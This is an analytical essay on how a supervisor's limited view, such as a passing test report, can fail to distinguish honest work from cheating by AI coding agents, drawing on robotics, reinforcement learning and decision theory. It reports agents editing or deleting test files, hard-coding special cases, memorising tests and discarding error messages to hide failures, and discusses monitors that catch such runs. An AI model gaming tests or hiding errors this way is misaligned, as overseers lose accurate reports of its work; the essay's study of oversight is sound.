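# When a supervisor's view cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions

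## What the supervisor sees and what it cannot tell apart

In robotics and machine learning, perceptual aliasing occurs when a system cannot see the difference between situations that need different responses. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) coined the term for agents whose internal picture of the world represents different outside states as the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) illustrates it with a robot that can see only forward. Whether the robot should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way. A rule that chooses a movement from the current view alone will choose the same movement in both situations, and it will be wrong in one of them.

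People who supervise AI systems are often in the robot's position. Someone who approves the work of a coding agent (an AI system that edits a program's files and runs commands to finish a task) usually reads a test report or a closing message, and very different work can produce the same report. We need a few terms to explain when such a summary is enough to act on, how much is lost when it isn't, and what would fix it.

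### Situations, views and cells

A *situation* is the full state of affairs that determines which actions are right, including what the agent has done as well as how things stand at the end. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of AI systems that learn from human ratings, therefore treats the human evaluator as rating the whole sequence of states.

A *view* is a function that assigns to each situation what the supervisor sees of it. Roboticists define sensors the same way. *Sensors*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives some toy examples that observe an integer. One reports only whether the number is odd or even, another reports only its sign, and a "null sensor" always returns zero. A *cell* is the set of all situations that look the same through a given view. The sign sensor makes three cells, which are the positive numbers,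 the negative numbers, and zero, so zero is the only number it identifies exactly. The null sensor makes a single cell containing every number.

Each situation also has its *acceptable actions*, the set of actions that count as right in it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the supervisor has observed. A policy that uses only the current signal must treat all the situations in a cell alike. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theory of what evaluators of AI can and cannot establish, proves the general version, that if two inputs produce the same percept, then anything computed from the percept is the same for both.

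*Aliasing* occurs when situations in one cell call for different actions, so that no single action is acceptable in all of them. Much ambiguity does not meet this definition. LaValle (2009), in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, gives the example of a one-bit sensor pad at the entrance of a parking garage. The pad does not reveal what kind of car drove over it, how fast, or exactly where, but the barrier should rise in every case. In a proof about safety checks, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) likewise allows that an operator who cannot tell two states apart can still act safely by admitting only actions that are viable in both.

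Aliasing depends on the available actions as well as on the view. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for AI agents, includes a family of tasks in which the agent requests an operation and gets an ambiguous reply. The operation took effect in one version of the world but not in the other, and everything the agent has seen up to that point is identical. Retrying blindly duplicates the effect if the operation worked, while finishing without a retry leaves the effect missing if it didn't. The agent faces aliasing if it can choose only between those two actions, but a third action, checking whether the operation went through, is right in both versions.

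An observer's view includes everything that reaches it, even information nobody meant to send. To check that the two worlds looked identical, the benchmark's designers therefore compared their complete observation histories. Even if the replies had the same wording, a difference in their timing or in a file the agent could read would have let it tell the worlds apart.

### A coding agent and its test report

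Suppose a supervisor must approve or reject a patch (a proposed change to a program) and sees only whether the agent's tests passed. Four situations are possible. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Situation | What happened | Supervisor sees | Patch | Probability | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent fixed the bug | Pass | Correct | 0.60 | Approve |
| B | The agent edited the tests | Pass | Faulty | 0.10 | Reject |
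| C | The agent's fix does not work | Fail | Faulty | 0.20 | Reject |
| D | A server was down during the tests | Fail | Correct | 0.10 | Approve |

Approving a correct patch is worth 1, approving a faulty one is worth −4, and rejecting is worth 0. The verdicts in the last column follow from these values. Approving is better in A because the patch is correct, and rejecting is better in B because the patch is faulty.

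The view groups the situations into two cells, {A, B} and {C, D}, and both are aliased. Two signals and two verdicts allow only four policies. Approving on a pass and rejecting on a fail is wrong in B and D. Approving everything is wrong in B and C, rejecting everything is wrong in A and D, and approving only on a fail is wrong in A and C. Each policy is wrong in exactly one situation per cell, though the policies differ in how likely and how serious their mistakes are.

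Choosing at random does not help either. If the supervisor approves a passing patch with probability *p*, the verdict is right with probability *p* in A and 1 − *p* in B. These add up to 1, so making the verdict more reliable in one situation makes it equally less reliable in the other.

Nothing in the view warns the supervisor about B either. Mahran proves that if an observer cannot separate two inputs, its honest report about itself must be the same for both, so it cannot report that they differ when it is shown them one at a time. A supervisor could read a thousand passing reports and find nothing odd in any of them. Only someone who sees more, such as an engineer who opens the test file, can find out that the cell holds two kinds of work.

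B and D both have close counterparts in practice. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of agents that game their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the three commercial agents compared that deleted or modified the test file. Agents can also earn an undeserved pass without editing the tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a small study with programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution can pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, each time by leaving the tests alone and writing a special case into its own code to satisfy the bad test. *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that memorised the tests in lookup tables instead of writing a real implementation. Incorrect code can also pass without any cheating if the tests check too little. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which insufficient test coverage let through up to 28.4% of incorrect patches.

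Programmers are just as familiar with the opposite error, a correct patch with a failing report. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability and computing resources among the things that affect test results. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, some because their tests reject working submissions. Guan and colleagues add that automatic scripts frequently mark functionally correct code as wrong because of trivial formatting differences. These figures come from different benchmarks and agents, and none of them supports the particular value of 0.10 for B or D, but they make it hard to argue that either value should be zero.

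### Noise, inattention and unsettled wishes

A supervisor can reach a wrong verdict for reasons unrelated to aliasing, and those errors need different remedies.

The inability to tell situations apart is most likely to be confused with random noise. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012), a survey of decision-making by agents that cannot fully observe the state of the world, contrasts two sensors in a world with two possible states. One is right 80% of the time in either state, and the other always gives the same reading in both. The 80% sensor is a *noisy view*, which assigns to each situation a probability distribution over signals. Each of its readings gives some evidence about the state, and if its errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 90% of the time. The constant sensor has no random error, but even a million of its readings give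 no evidence about the state. LaValle stresses that a perfectly accurate and reliable sensor can still leave an enormous amount unknown, although uncertainty is often treated as a matter of measurement error. In the example, the test report is accurate even in B, where the tests did pass.

The line between the two depends partly on how "situation" is defined. Suppose it meant only whether the patch is correct. Correct patches have a total probability of 0.70, of which 0.10 comes with a failing report, so the report would be wrong for one correct patch in seven. For faulty patches, the rate would be 0.10 out of 0.30, or one in three. The supervisor would make the same mistakes as before, but they would now be described as noise. Mahran does the reverse and counts the source of randomness as part of the input, which turns a noisy response into a fixed function. The finer description has a practical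 advantage here because it keeps B and D apart. Rerunning the tests tomorrow will probably clear up D, if the server has recovered, but will never clear up B.

A different failure occurs when the supervisor has the evidence but does not use it. In Mahran's terms, separating two cases is necessary but not sufficient for answering both correctly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise lists the detectability of errors and the overseer's ability to identify them as separate conditions for catching mistakes. In Ghosh's study, a keyword filter and a language model acting as judge both had the full record of the same 55 cheating runs. The filter caught 13 and the language model caught all 55. The evidence the filter missed was already in the record, so a wider view would not have fixed the problem. With human overseers, the problem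 can grow over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of research on automation to argue that overseeing AI agents itself degrades the overseer.

The line between what a supervisor can see and how well they use it is not always clear. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. We could say that the whole story was in view and the readers failed to use it, or that the unread pages were never in view. The second description seems more useful for a supervisor with a fixed time budget, but it makes the view depend on the person. Of five participants working without AI help, four scored 49% and the fifth scored 89%, with the same texts and time limit.

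Finally, a supervisor may see everything and still not know what to prefer. A patch might fix the bug but slow the program, in a company that has never decided how much speed matters. Observing the agent more closely would not settle whether to accept the patch. In the four-situation example, the values are fixed and known, so a supervisor who learned the whole story of B would reject the patch at once. Lang and colleagues also assume one evaluator with a fixed standard, and distinguish their problem from work on evaluators whose preferences vary in ways nobody observes. Both problems can occur together in practice, but this restriction isolates the effect of a limited view.

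### Why evaluators of AI see less than the agent does

Some of the gap arises because agents read web pages, call software tools and run long series of commands, and much of this happens in the background by default. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or thumbs down to answers that draw on online material the users never open. An agent's own actions can further reduce what the supervisor sees. In the paper's running example, an agent installing software can discard its error messages, after which a log without errors is consistent with both an untouched system and a failed installation.

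An evaluator could in principle look in more places. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, distinguishes four in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its written reasoning, its actions on the outside world, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind that summary, describes watching actions alone as a floor for oversight that is not sufficient on its own. It works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, so the evaluator can tell them apart from innocent ones.

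A supervisor also misses much for lack of time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that detailed supervision may be feasible for one agent but not for hundreds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had already raised this concern as "scalable oversight", which originally meant the problem of supervising well with only a limited number of careful checks. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers rely on something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. That check cannot distinguish a clean office from one with the mess under the rug.

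The phrase has since taken on a broader meaning. Bowman and colleagues use it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research on how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which compares the 2016 and 2022 definitions, found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. The two senses involve different problems. The user in the office example would recognise the mess if given a few hours to look around, so the problem is how little the user can see. A supervisor who lacks the skill to judge the work might read every line the agent wrote and still approve a faulty patch.

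## When a view is enough to choose an action or to judge one

The test report is a poor guide to the four patches because each of its two results covers patches that need opposite verdicts. Many summaries omit just as much without doing harm. Whether a view is good enough depends on whether the supervisor has to choose an action, judge one that an agent proposes, or rank several options, because each task requires the cells to meet different conditions.

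### What a supervisor can work out from a view

In situation *s*, the supervisor sees the signal *v*(*s*). If a rule *f* assigns a verdict, a score, an alarm or anything else to every situation, and whoever applies it looks only at the signal, then *f*(*s*) = *g*(*v*(*s*)) for some function *g*. Any such rule is constant on each cell of the view, because two situations *s* and *t* in the same cell have *v*(*s*) = *v*(*t*) and therefore *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*).

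Conversely, suppose *f* takes a single value on each cell. For each signal, pick any situation that produces it and let *g* return the value of *f* there. The choice makes no difference, because all the situations that produce one signal form one cell. So a supervisor can work out *f* from the view exactly when *f* is constant on each cell. Mahran, whose theory of evaluation rests on this fact, says in that case that *f* "factors through" the view. With the sign sensor from LaValle's textbook, an observer can work out whether the number's square is positive, but not whether the number is even. The square is positive for every positive or negative number, and it is not positive for zero.

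The argument covers only what the view reveals, not whether the supervisor can use it. It also assumes that the supervisor responds only to the current signal. A supervisor who remembers earlier signals has a finer view, because the whole history then serves as the signal.

### Choosing, judging and ranking

Let *R*(*s*) be the set of acceptable actions in situation *s*. A supervisor who relies on the view can always choose an acceptable action if and only if every cell has at least one action that belongs to *R*(*s*) for all situations *s* in the cell. A policy based on the view picks one action per cell, so if a cell has no such action, the policy is wrong in at least one of that cell's situations. If every cell has one, a policy that picks it is never wrong.

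Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, used this condition to find out what a learning agent can ignore. They call a variable "policy irrelevant" if some action is optimal whatever value the variable has. Their main example is a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid that must fetch a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. Until the passenger is on board, the destination is irrelevant because the taxi has to reach the passenger first. Afterwards, the taxi needs to know the destination except on four squares near the bottom of the grid, where the layout makes "north" an optimal move for every destination.

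Judging an action is harder than choosing one. The agent proposes an action *a*, and the supervisor must say whether *a* belongs to *R*(*s*). The supervisor gives the same verdict on *a* in every situation in a cell, so if *a* is acceptable in *s* but not in *t*, and the two share a cell, the verdict will be wrong in one of them. A supervisor can therefore judge every proposal correctly only if *R*(*s*) is the same set throughout each cell. When it is, a list of acceptable actions for each signal is enough.

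Suppose a delivery robot stands at a road crossing, and its supervisor's camera cannot see past a parked van. Both "wait" and "go" are acceptable if the road behind the van is empty, but only "wait" is acceptable if a car is coming. A supervisor who gives the orders can say "wait" and be right in both situations. A supervisor who reviews the robot's proposal to go has no safe verdict, since approval is wrong if a car is coming and refusal is wrong if the road is empty. However, a view that is enough to judge every possible proposal is also enough to choose an action, as long as every situation has some acceptable action. With such a view, the same actions are acceptable in all the situations the supervisor cannot tell apart, so the supervisor can order any of them.

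The supervisor at the crossing can still choose which kind of error to make. If it refuses every action that is not acceptable in all the situations in the cell, it lets no wrong action through, but it also refuses some right ones and marks the robot down for proposing to cross an empty road. The robot may also be able to see past the van and propose crossing only when the way is clear. The supervisor could then infer from the proposal that the road is clear, even though the camera can't show it. But a supervisor who relies on that inference is trusting the robot and no longer judging it.

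The condition for judging finished work is even simpler. The situation already includes what the agent did, so each cell must contain only good work or only bad work. The cell {A, B} fails this condition because it contains both an honest fix and edited tests.

Someone who must rank the options needs their order to be the same in every situation in the cell. If action *a* does at least as well as *b* in one situation, it must do so in all the others that look the same. The payoffs themselves can vary. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, cite a study of hospital discharge in which the priority order of patients depends on how much an extra day in hospital changes their risk of readmission, not on the level of that risk. Cao and Zhou themselves study summaries that preserve the differences between actions' long-run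 payoffs. These contain less than a summary of all the payoffs and more than a record of the best action. Knowing the difference as well as the best action is useful because, with two actions, the difference is exactly the payoff lost by choosing the wrong one.

Whether ranking actions is harder than judging them depends on what makes an action acceptable. If only the best actions are acceptable, anyone who can rank actions can also judge them, because the ranking shows which are best. Someone who can judge them may still be unable to rank them, because two situations can have the same best action but different rankings of the rest. Now suppose an action is acceptable when its payoff reaches a fixed threshold, say 0. If "go" is worth 5 and "wait" 4 in one situation, and they are worth −2 and −3 in another that looks the same to the rater, then "go" is better in both, but both actions are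 acceptable in the first situation and neither is in the second. A rater who can always tell which of two actions is better therefore may not know whether either is acceptable.

Raters often compare two finished pieces of work, and the same condition applies if we treat the pair as the situation. A patch with a passing report may be A or B, and one with a failing report may be C or D. The patch that passed is better if the pair is A and C but worse if it is B and D, so a rater who sees only the reports cannot rank the two patches.

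### Why checking pairs of situations is not enough

Comparing situations that look alike two at a time can show that a view is enough to judge an action, but not that it is enough to choose one. It works for judging because if every two situations in a cell have the same acceptable actions, they all do. Choosing requires one action that is acceptable in every situation in the cell, and there may be none even when every two situations share one. Suppose three faults could lie behind the same warning light, and the acceptable remedies are {a, b} for the first fault, {b, c} for the second and {a, c} for the third. Any two faults have a remedy in common, but no remedy works for all three, because a fails for the second fault, b for the third and c for the first. A technician who sees only the light will therefore sometimes choose wrongly.

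The smallest examples of this kind have three actions. With only two, such as approve and reject, if neither is acceptable in every situation, then one situation rules out the first and another rules out the second, so those two situations share no acceptable action. More generally, if none of the *n* available actions is acceptable throughout a cell, then for each action some situation rules it out, and those situations, at most *n* of them, have no acceptable action in common. Checking every group of up to *n* situations is therefore enough.

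Roboticists encountered this problem when they tried to reduce the memory used by simple robots. *Cover Combinatorial Filters and their Minimization Problem (Extended Version)* (Zhang and Shell, 2020) describes a drone that can drive or fly around a house and senses only changes in brightness. It must fly over the grass outside and the spills in the pantry, and it must drive in the bedroom to keep the noise down. In the living room and the kitchen it may do either. Zhang and Shell merge a group of states only if at least one output is allowed in all of them. A designer should not settle the free choices too early, because they affect how much memory the controller needs. The smallest controller needs four memory states if the drone flies in the living room and the kitchen, but only three if it flies in the living room and drives in the kitchen.

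Learning algorithms also tend to settle such choices early. Jong and Stone note that most look for one optimal action per state rather than all of them. Two states that share an optimal action can then appear to need different ones because the learner broke a tie differently in each. Jong and Stone therefore ran the learner 25 times and tested statistically whether some action was consistently as good as any other.

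They also point out that variables can be irrelevant individually but not jointly. If a state description contains two copies of an important variable, the agent can ignore either copy but not both. Someone who trims a supervisor's report one field at a time, checking each removal against the original full report, could therefore remove both fields that reveal an edited test file.

Approximate comparisons add another difficulty because they may not be transitive. If two values are "similar" when they differ by at most 1, then 0 is similar to 1 and 1 is similar to 2, but 0 is not similar to 2. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) lists several pairwise conditions for grouping states, and some of them are not transitive.

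### When one action is always acceptable

If some action is acceptable in every situation, the supervisor can order it without looking, so any view is enough for choosing, even the one from LaValle's null sensor. Stopping, waiting and asking a person are the usual candidates.

Often, though, an action is acceptable in every situation only because the standard is low. In the patch example, rejection is not acceptable in A or D, where approval is worth more. Suppose the company decides that any action is acceptable as long as no faulty patch gets in. Rejection then becomes acceptable in all four situations, and the supervisor no longer needs the test report to choose an acceptable action. But 70% of the patches are correct, and a supervisor who rejects everything loses them all. The acceptable sets do not reflect this loss, which is one reason to work with expected payoffs as well. A safe default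 also does not help the supervisor judge other actions. At the crossing, "wait" was always acceptable, but the supervisor still could not assess a proposal to go.

Halting can also be unsafe, as when a robot stops halfway across a road. Designers therefore have to check that the default action is acceptable in every situation where the system might use it.

Asking gives up less than stopping because it brings in new information. But asking is also an action, so a rule for when to ask must also treat situations that look the same to the supervisor in the same way. A supervisor who plans to open the test file only in suspicious cases cannot pick out B, which looks exactly like A. The supervisor can check either every passing patch or some of them at random. With the made-up probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, checking every passing patch would turn up nothing six times for each edited test it found.

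Someone also has to know what to ask. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) use "suspension" for cases where people know which variable matters but not its value this time. In their example, a company replaces its instruction to send complex cases to a human. The new, more specific instruction is to escalate when the system cannot reliably tell what type of need the customer has. Such a rule works only for variables someone has already identified. For example, nobody will ask whether an agent edited the tests until someone realizes that agents might do this.

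### Tests that an evaluator can grade

Mahran applies the judging condition to the evaluation of AI systems. A *test* is a set of cases with a rule that gives the acceptable replies for each case. An evaluator can *grade* the test if cases that look the same to the evaluator always have the same acceptable replies. For example, a language model that scores a benchmark against reference answers can grade the benchmark if it can distinguish every two questions whose reference answers differ.

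In one of Mahran's worked examples, a judge evaluates solutions that each have a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each containing one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. This judge can grade a test with the question "What is the final answer?" but not one with the question "Is the reasoning valid?", because the acceptable reply is "valid" for one solution in each cell and "flawed" for the other. A longer rubric won't help if it still covers only the final answer.

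An evaluator can still mark a test of the second kind, but some of the marks will be wrong. The evaluator gives the same mark to any two cases in the same cell, because they look alike to it. Under the test's rule, some pair of these cases should get different marks, so in at least one of the two the evaluator accepts a wrong reply or rejects a right one.

A related result concerns aliasing in the system being tested. If the system cannot tell two cases apart, and no reply is correct for both, it gives both the same reply and gets at least one wrong. In Mahran's example, a system that has to repeat the final answer misreads an 8 as a 3, so it gives the same reply for both numbers and must get one of them wrong. The error occurs whether or not an evaluator can detect it.

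A system that cannot tell two cases apart can guess, but it is unlikely to get both right. If its reply suits the first case with probability *p*, it suits the second with probability at most 1 − *p*. The chance of getting both right is therefore at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one quarter. If the evaluator tries each case *m* times, the chance that every reply is right is at most 1 in 4ᵐ. Mahran proves this for one particular test, but the argument applies to any two cases that look the same to the system and have no correct reply in common.

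The two results differ at the crossing. An evaluator who cannot see past the van cannot grade the robot's choices there, but a robot with the same blocked view is not forced into an error, because it can always wait. The corollary about forced errors also covers only pairs of cases, so it does not catch the three faults behind the warning light, any two of which share a correct reply though all three do not. Elsewhere Mahran uses the full condition, that a system can pass a test only if each of the system's cells has a reply that is acceptable in every case in that cell.

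### Merging states in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers often simplify the agent's problem by treating a group of states as one, which they call state abstraction. Each group is a cell in the sense used here. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the known methods into five types according to what the merged states must have in common. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of such a problem.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what each type guarantees for two ways of finding a policy. Planning computes a policy from a model of the merged problem. Q-learning estimates each action's *value*, the reward it will eventually bring, from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate.

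| What merged states must share | Planning on merged states | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

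In the last row, the merged states have the same best action, so an optimal policy doesn't need to distinguish between them. An agent that already knew that policy could follow it on the merged states. But an agent that has to work out the policy from the merged states may arrive at a different one.

A small example with the same structure as one in Jong and Stone's paper shows why. A robot stands at a junction between two corridors, each ending at a door. Taking the left corridor gives no reward, and taking the right one gives a reward of 1. At the left door, opening gives 3 and knocking gives 2. At the right door, opening gives 1 and knocking gives 0. The best plan is to go left and open the door, for a total of 3, while going right and opening the door gives only 2. If the two doors look the same to the robot, it can still follow the best plan, because opening is best at both.

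But a learner that treats the doors as one state gives them a single value, *m*, somewhere between 1 and 3. It then estimates that going left is worth *m* and going right is worth 1 + *m*. Going right looks better by 1 whatever *m* is, so the robot learns to go right and ends up with 2. More practice won't help, because no value of *m* is correct for both doors.

The merged view is enough to choose an action at either door, but not at the junction, where the robot has to compare arriving at one door with arriving at the other. Even the ranking condition holds at the doors, since opening beats knocking by exactly 1 at both. Cao and Zhou warn of this problem with their own summaries, which preserve the differences between actions but not the overall level of payoff. The condition in the fourth row of the table prevents it by requiring the best action to have the same value in all the merged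 states, which would keep the two doors separate.

Abel concludes that an agent can learn a good policy only if its view can express one, but that this alone does not ensure that the agent will learn it. Jong and Stone trace the point to a 1995 thesis by McCallum. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an abstraction that preserved only the best action dropped three of four state variables, more than any other type of abstraction they tried. However, a planner using the remaining variable computed a suboptimal policy.

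Whether the learner fails also depends on how it learns. A method that tries complete policies and compares their total rewards would find that left-then-open earns 3 and right-then-open earns 2. Walsh and colleagues note that such policy search may still work. Jong and Stone let the agent ignore a variable only while it carries out a chosen routine, and credit the routine with the value of the actual state where it ends. This avoids the error only if the agent can see the full state when it needs to.

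*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) presents an algorithm that can learn from the restricted view itself in some environments. In the paper's main example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor and earns a total of 0 if it walks all the way to the right and −1 if it leaves on the left. Going right is best everywhere, so an agent that cannot distinguish the squares inside the corridor can still act perfectly. But ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, because the squares have different values. With the new algorithm, the agent chooses an action when it enters a group of states it cannot distinguish, and repeats that action until its observation changes. The group then has the value of the square where the agent enters, and the algorithm soon learned to go right.

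Eberhard and colleagues prove that this works whenever rearranging the entrances to each group would not change which policy is best. The two doors do not meet that condition, because if the corridors led to the opposite doors, going right would give a total reward of 1 + 3 = 4 and would be the best choice. The proof therefore does not cover the original layout.

### Who decides what is acceptable

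All these conditions take the sets of acceptable actions as given. A critic might object that a supervisor who knew which actions were right would have little need for a theory of views.

The objection is correct that the theory needs a standard from somewhere. Any view that merges two situations, *s* and *t*, fails under a standard that calls for approval in *s* and rejection in *t*. The same view can also be perfect or useless, depending on the standard. For example, a test report is enough to judge whether the tests passed, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the patch is correct. Mahran accepts this and lets a test fix its cases and its rule, "whoever supplies them".

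But someone other than the supervisor can supply the standard. A designer can check a view once, somewhere with full access, and the supervisor can then use it many times without that access. Jong and Stone proposed much the same for learning agents. Their agent learned the full taxi problem in 25 separate runs of about 75,000 steps each, which showed what it could ignore in similar problems later. Walsh and colleagues likewise accept a "daunting" search for a good abstraction because the abstraction can be reused in later problems. Such a check is only as good as the match between the setting where it was made and the setting where the view is used. An engineer who audited test reports before any agent had edited a test file might have found that every passing report meant the same thing.

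Requiring an exact match between situations may also be too strict. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that methods that merge only identical situations cannot merge any when no two are exactly alike. The choosing condition is easier to meet, because situations can differ in every other way as long as they share one acceptable action.

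A more serious difficulty is that people may have written down only part of their standard. Li and Zhao give the example of a customer service rule that staff should empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. A view designed around this rule would show whether a customer is upset, and it would pass any check against the written rule. But some upset customers want sympathy, while others just want to know how much money they will get back and become angrier if staff keep sympathising. Experienced staff know this, though it isn't in the rule.

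Li and Zhao suggest starting from failures. People compare a case in which a rule worked with a similar one in which it failed, and look for the single variable that explains the difference. They need to recognise a bad result, which is much easier than listing the acceptable actions in every situation, and be willing to report it. Li and Zhao warn that staff may keep quiet if the records are permanent and include their names.

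If even one pair of cases looks the same to the supervisor, but an action is right in one case and wrong in the other, the supervisor cannot judge that action from this view, whatever the rest of the standard turns out to be. The supervisor may still be able to choose well, because a different action, such as asking the customer what they wanted, might be right in both cases.

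## The cost of deciding on an insufficient view

A supervisor who cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions still has to choose a policy, and some policies are much worse than others. From the probability of each situation and the payoff of each action in it, the supervisor can work out which policy loses least on average and how much a better view would be worth.

### The value and the loss of a view

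The *value* of a view is the expected payoff of the best policy that uses it. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of situation *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) the payoff of action *a* in it. For each signal, the best policy picks the action with the highest total of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over the situations that produce that signal. The value is the sum of these totals. The *loss* of the view is the difference between this value and the expected payoff with full information, when the supervisor could pick the best action for each situation.

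| Signal | Approve | Reject | Best verdict in each situation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (A, B) | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fail (C, D) | 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The best policy is to approve on a pass and reject on a fail, which earns 0.20 per patch. A supervisor with full information would earn 0.70, so the loss is 0.50. B and D are equally likely, but B accounts for four fifths of the loss because approving a faulty patch loses 4 and rejecting a correct one forgoes only 1.

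Without a report, the supervisor could approve every patch, for a payoff of 0.70 − 1.20 = −0.50 per patch, or reject every patch, for 0. The report therefore improves the payoff by 0.20 per patch. Some economists call this improvement "value", as in the lecture notes *Unraveling* (2015). The two definitions agree here because the best payoff without a report is 0.

No one can do better on average than the best policy based on the signals they see, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses that policy's payoff as a benchmark. People may do worse. *Synthesizing Policies That Account For Human Execution Errors Caused By State Aliasing* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2021) considers people who follow a set policy but confuse similar states. They sometimes take the wrong action, and they hesitate when the states they have in mind call for different actions. In one example, a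 warehouse worker must choose a small, medium or large box for each product. If the penalty for using too big a box is small, telling the worker to always use the largest can yield a higher payoff than the policy that would be best if followed without error.

### How sure the supervisor has to be

Let *q* be the probability that a patch is correct, given the signal. Approving it earns *q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 4 on average, and rejecting it earns 0, so the supervisor should approve when *q* is at least 4/5.

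Doctors can use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. A benefit of 1 and a harm of 4 again give a threshold of 4/5. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If the −4 is already an average over faulty patches that cause trouble and those that never do, then *q* has to be the probability that the patch is correct, not the probability that it causes no trouble.

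A failing patch is correct with probability 1/3, far below the approval threshold. A passing patch is correct with probability 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, which is only slightly above it. If the probability of A stays at 0.60, approving passing patches has an expected value of 0.60 minus four times the probability of B. Approval therefore stops being the better choice once the probability of B exceeds 0.15, when more than 20% of passing patches are faulty.

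Suppose B rises to 0.20 and C falls to 0.10. A passing patch is then correct 75% of the time and a failing one 50% of the time, so the report still carries some information. But both figures are below 80%, so the supervisor rejects every patch and the report is worth nothing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point that a signal can change someone's beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision.

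### Guarantees and coin flips

A supervisor who distrusts the probabilities may prefer a guarantee. The *maximin* rule picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. Approving a passing patch could lose 4, and rejecting it never earns less than 0, so this supervisor rejects it. The supervisor rejects failing patches for the same reason. The test report therefore doesn't affect the decision, and the supervisor gets 0 instead of 0.20. The decision would be the same even if B had a probability of one in a million, as long as the supervisor could not rule B out.

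The guarantee also depends on the payoffs. Suppose rejecting a correct patch leaves a security hole open, with a loss of 10. The worst case for rejection is now worse than the worst case for approval, so the same cautious supervisor approves everything, including patches that failed their tests.

*Minimax regret* is less one-sided. Regret is the shortfall from the payoff of the best action in the actual situation. With the original payoffs, it is 4 for approving a faulty patch and 1 for rejecting a correct one. If the supervisor approves with probability *p*, the expected regret is 4*p* when the patch is faulty and 1 − *p* when it is correct. The larger of the two is smallest at *p* = 1/5, where both equal 0.8. However, this rule also does not account for how often patches are faulty. The supervisor approves a fifth of all patches, whether faulty or correct, and with the probabilities in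 the example loses an average of 0.10 per patch, which is worse than rejecting everything.

Whether randomising helps depends on the rule, as Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows:

- It never raises the expected payoff of a single decision, because a mixture of approving and rejecting earns an average of what each earns alone.
- It sometimes helps under maximin. With the original payoffs it doesn't, but in the security example, approving with probability 2/3 raises the worst-case average from −4 to about −2.67.
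- Under minimax regret with two actions, it always helps if each action is better in some situation.

These guarantees are averages over the coin flip, so a supervisor who flips a coin and then approves a patch still bears the whole risk of that patch. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) builds this into its axioms, which allow randomising to hedge only if it comes after the uncertain event. Manski notes that the same formulas apply to a planner who divides a large group of people between two treatments. That planner does hedge, because some people get each treatment.

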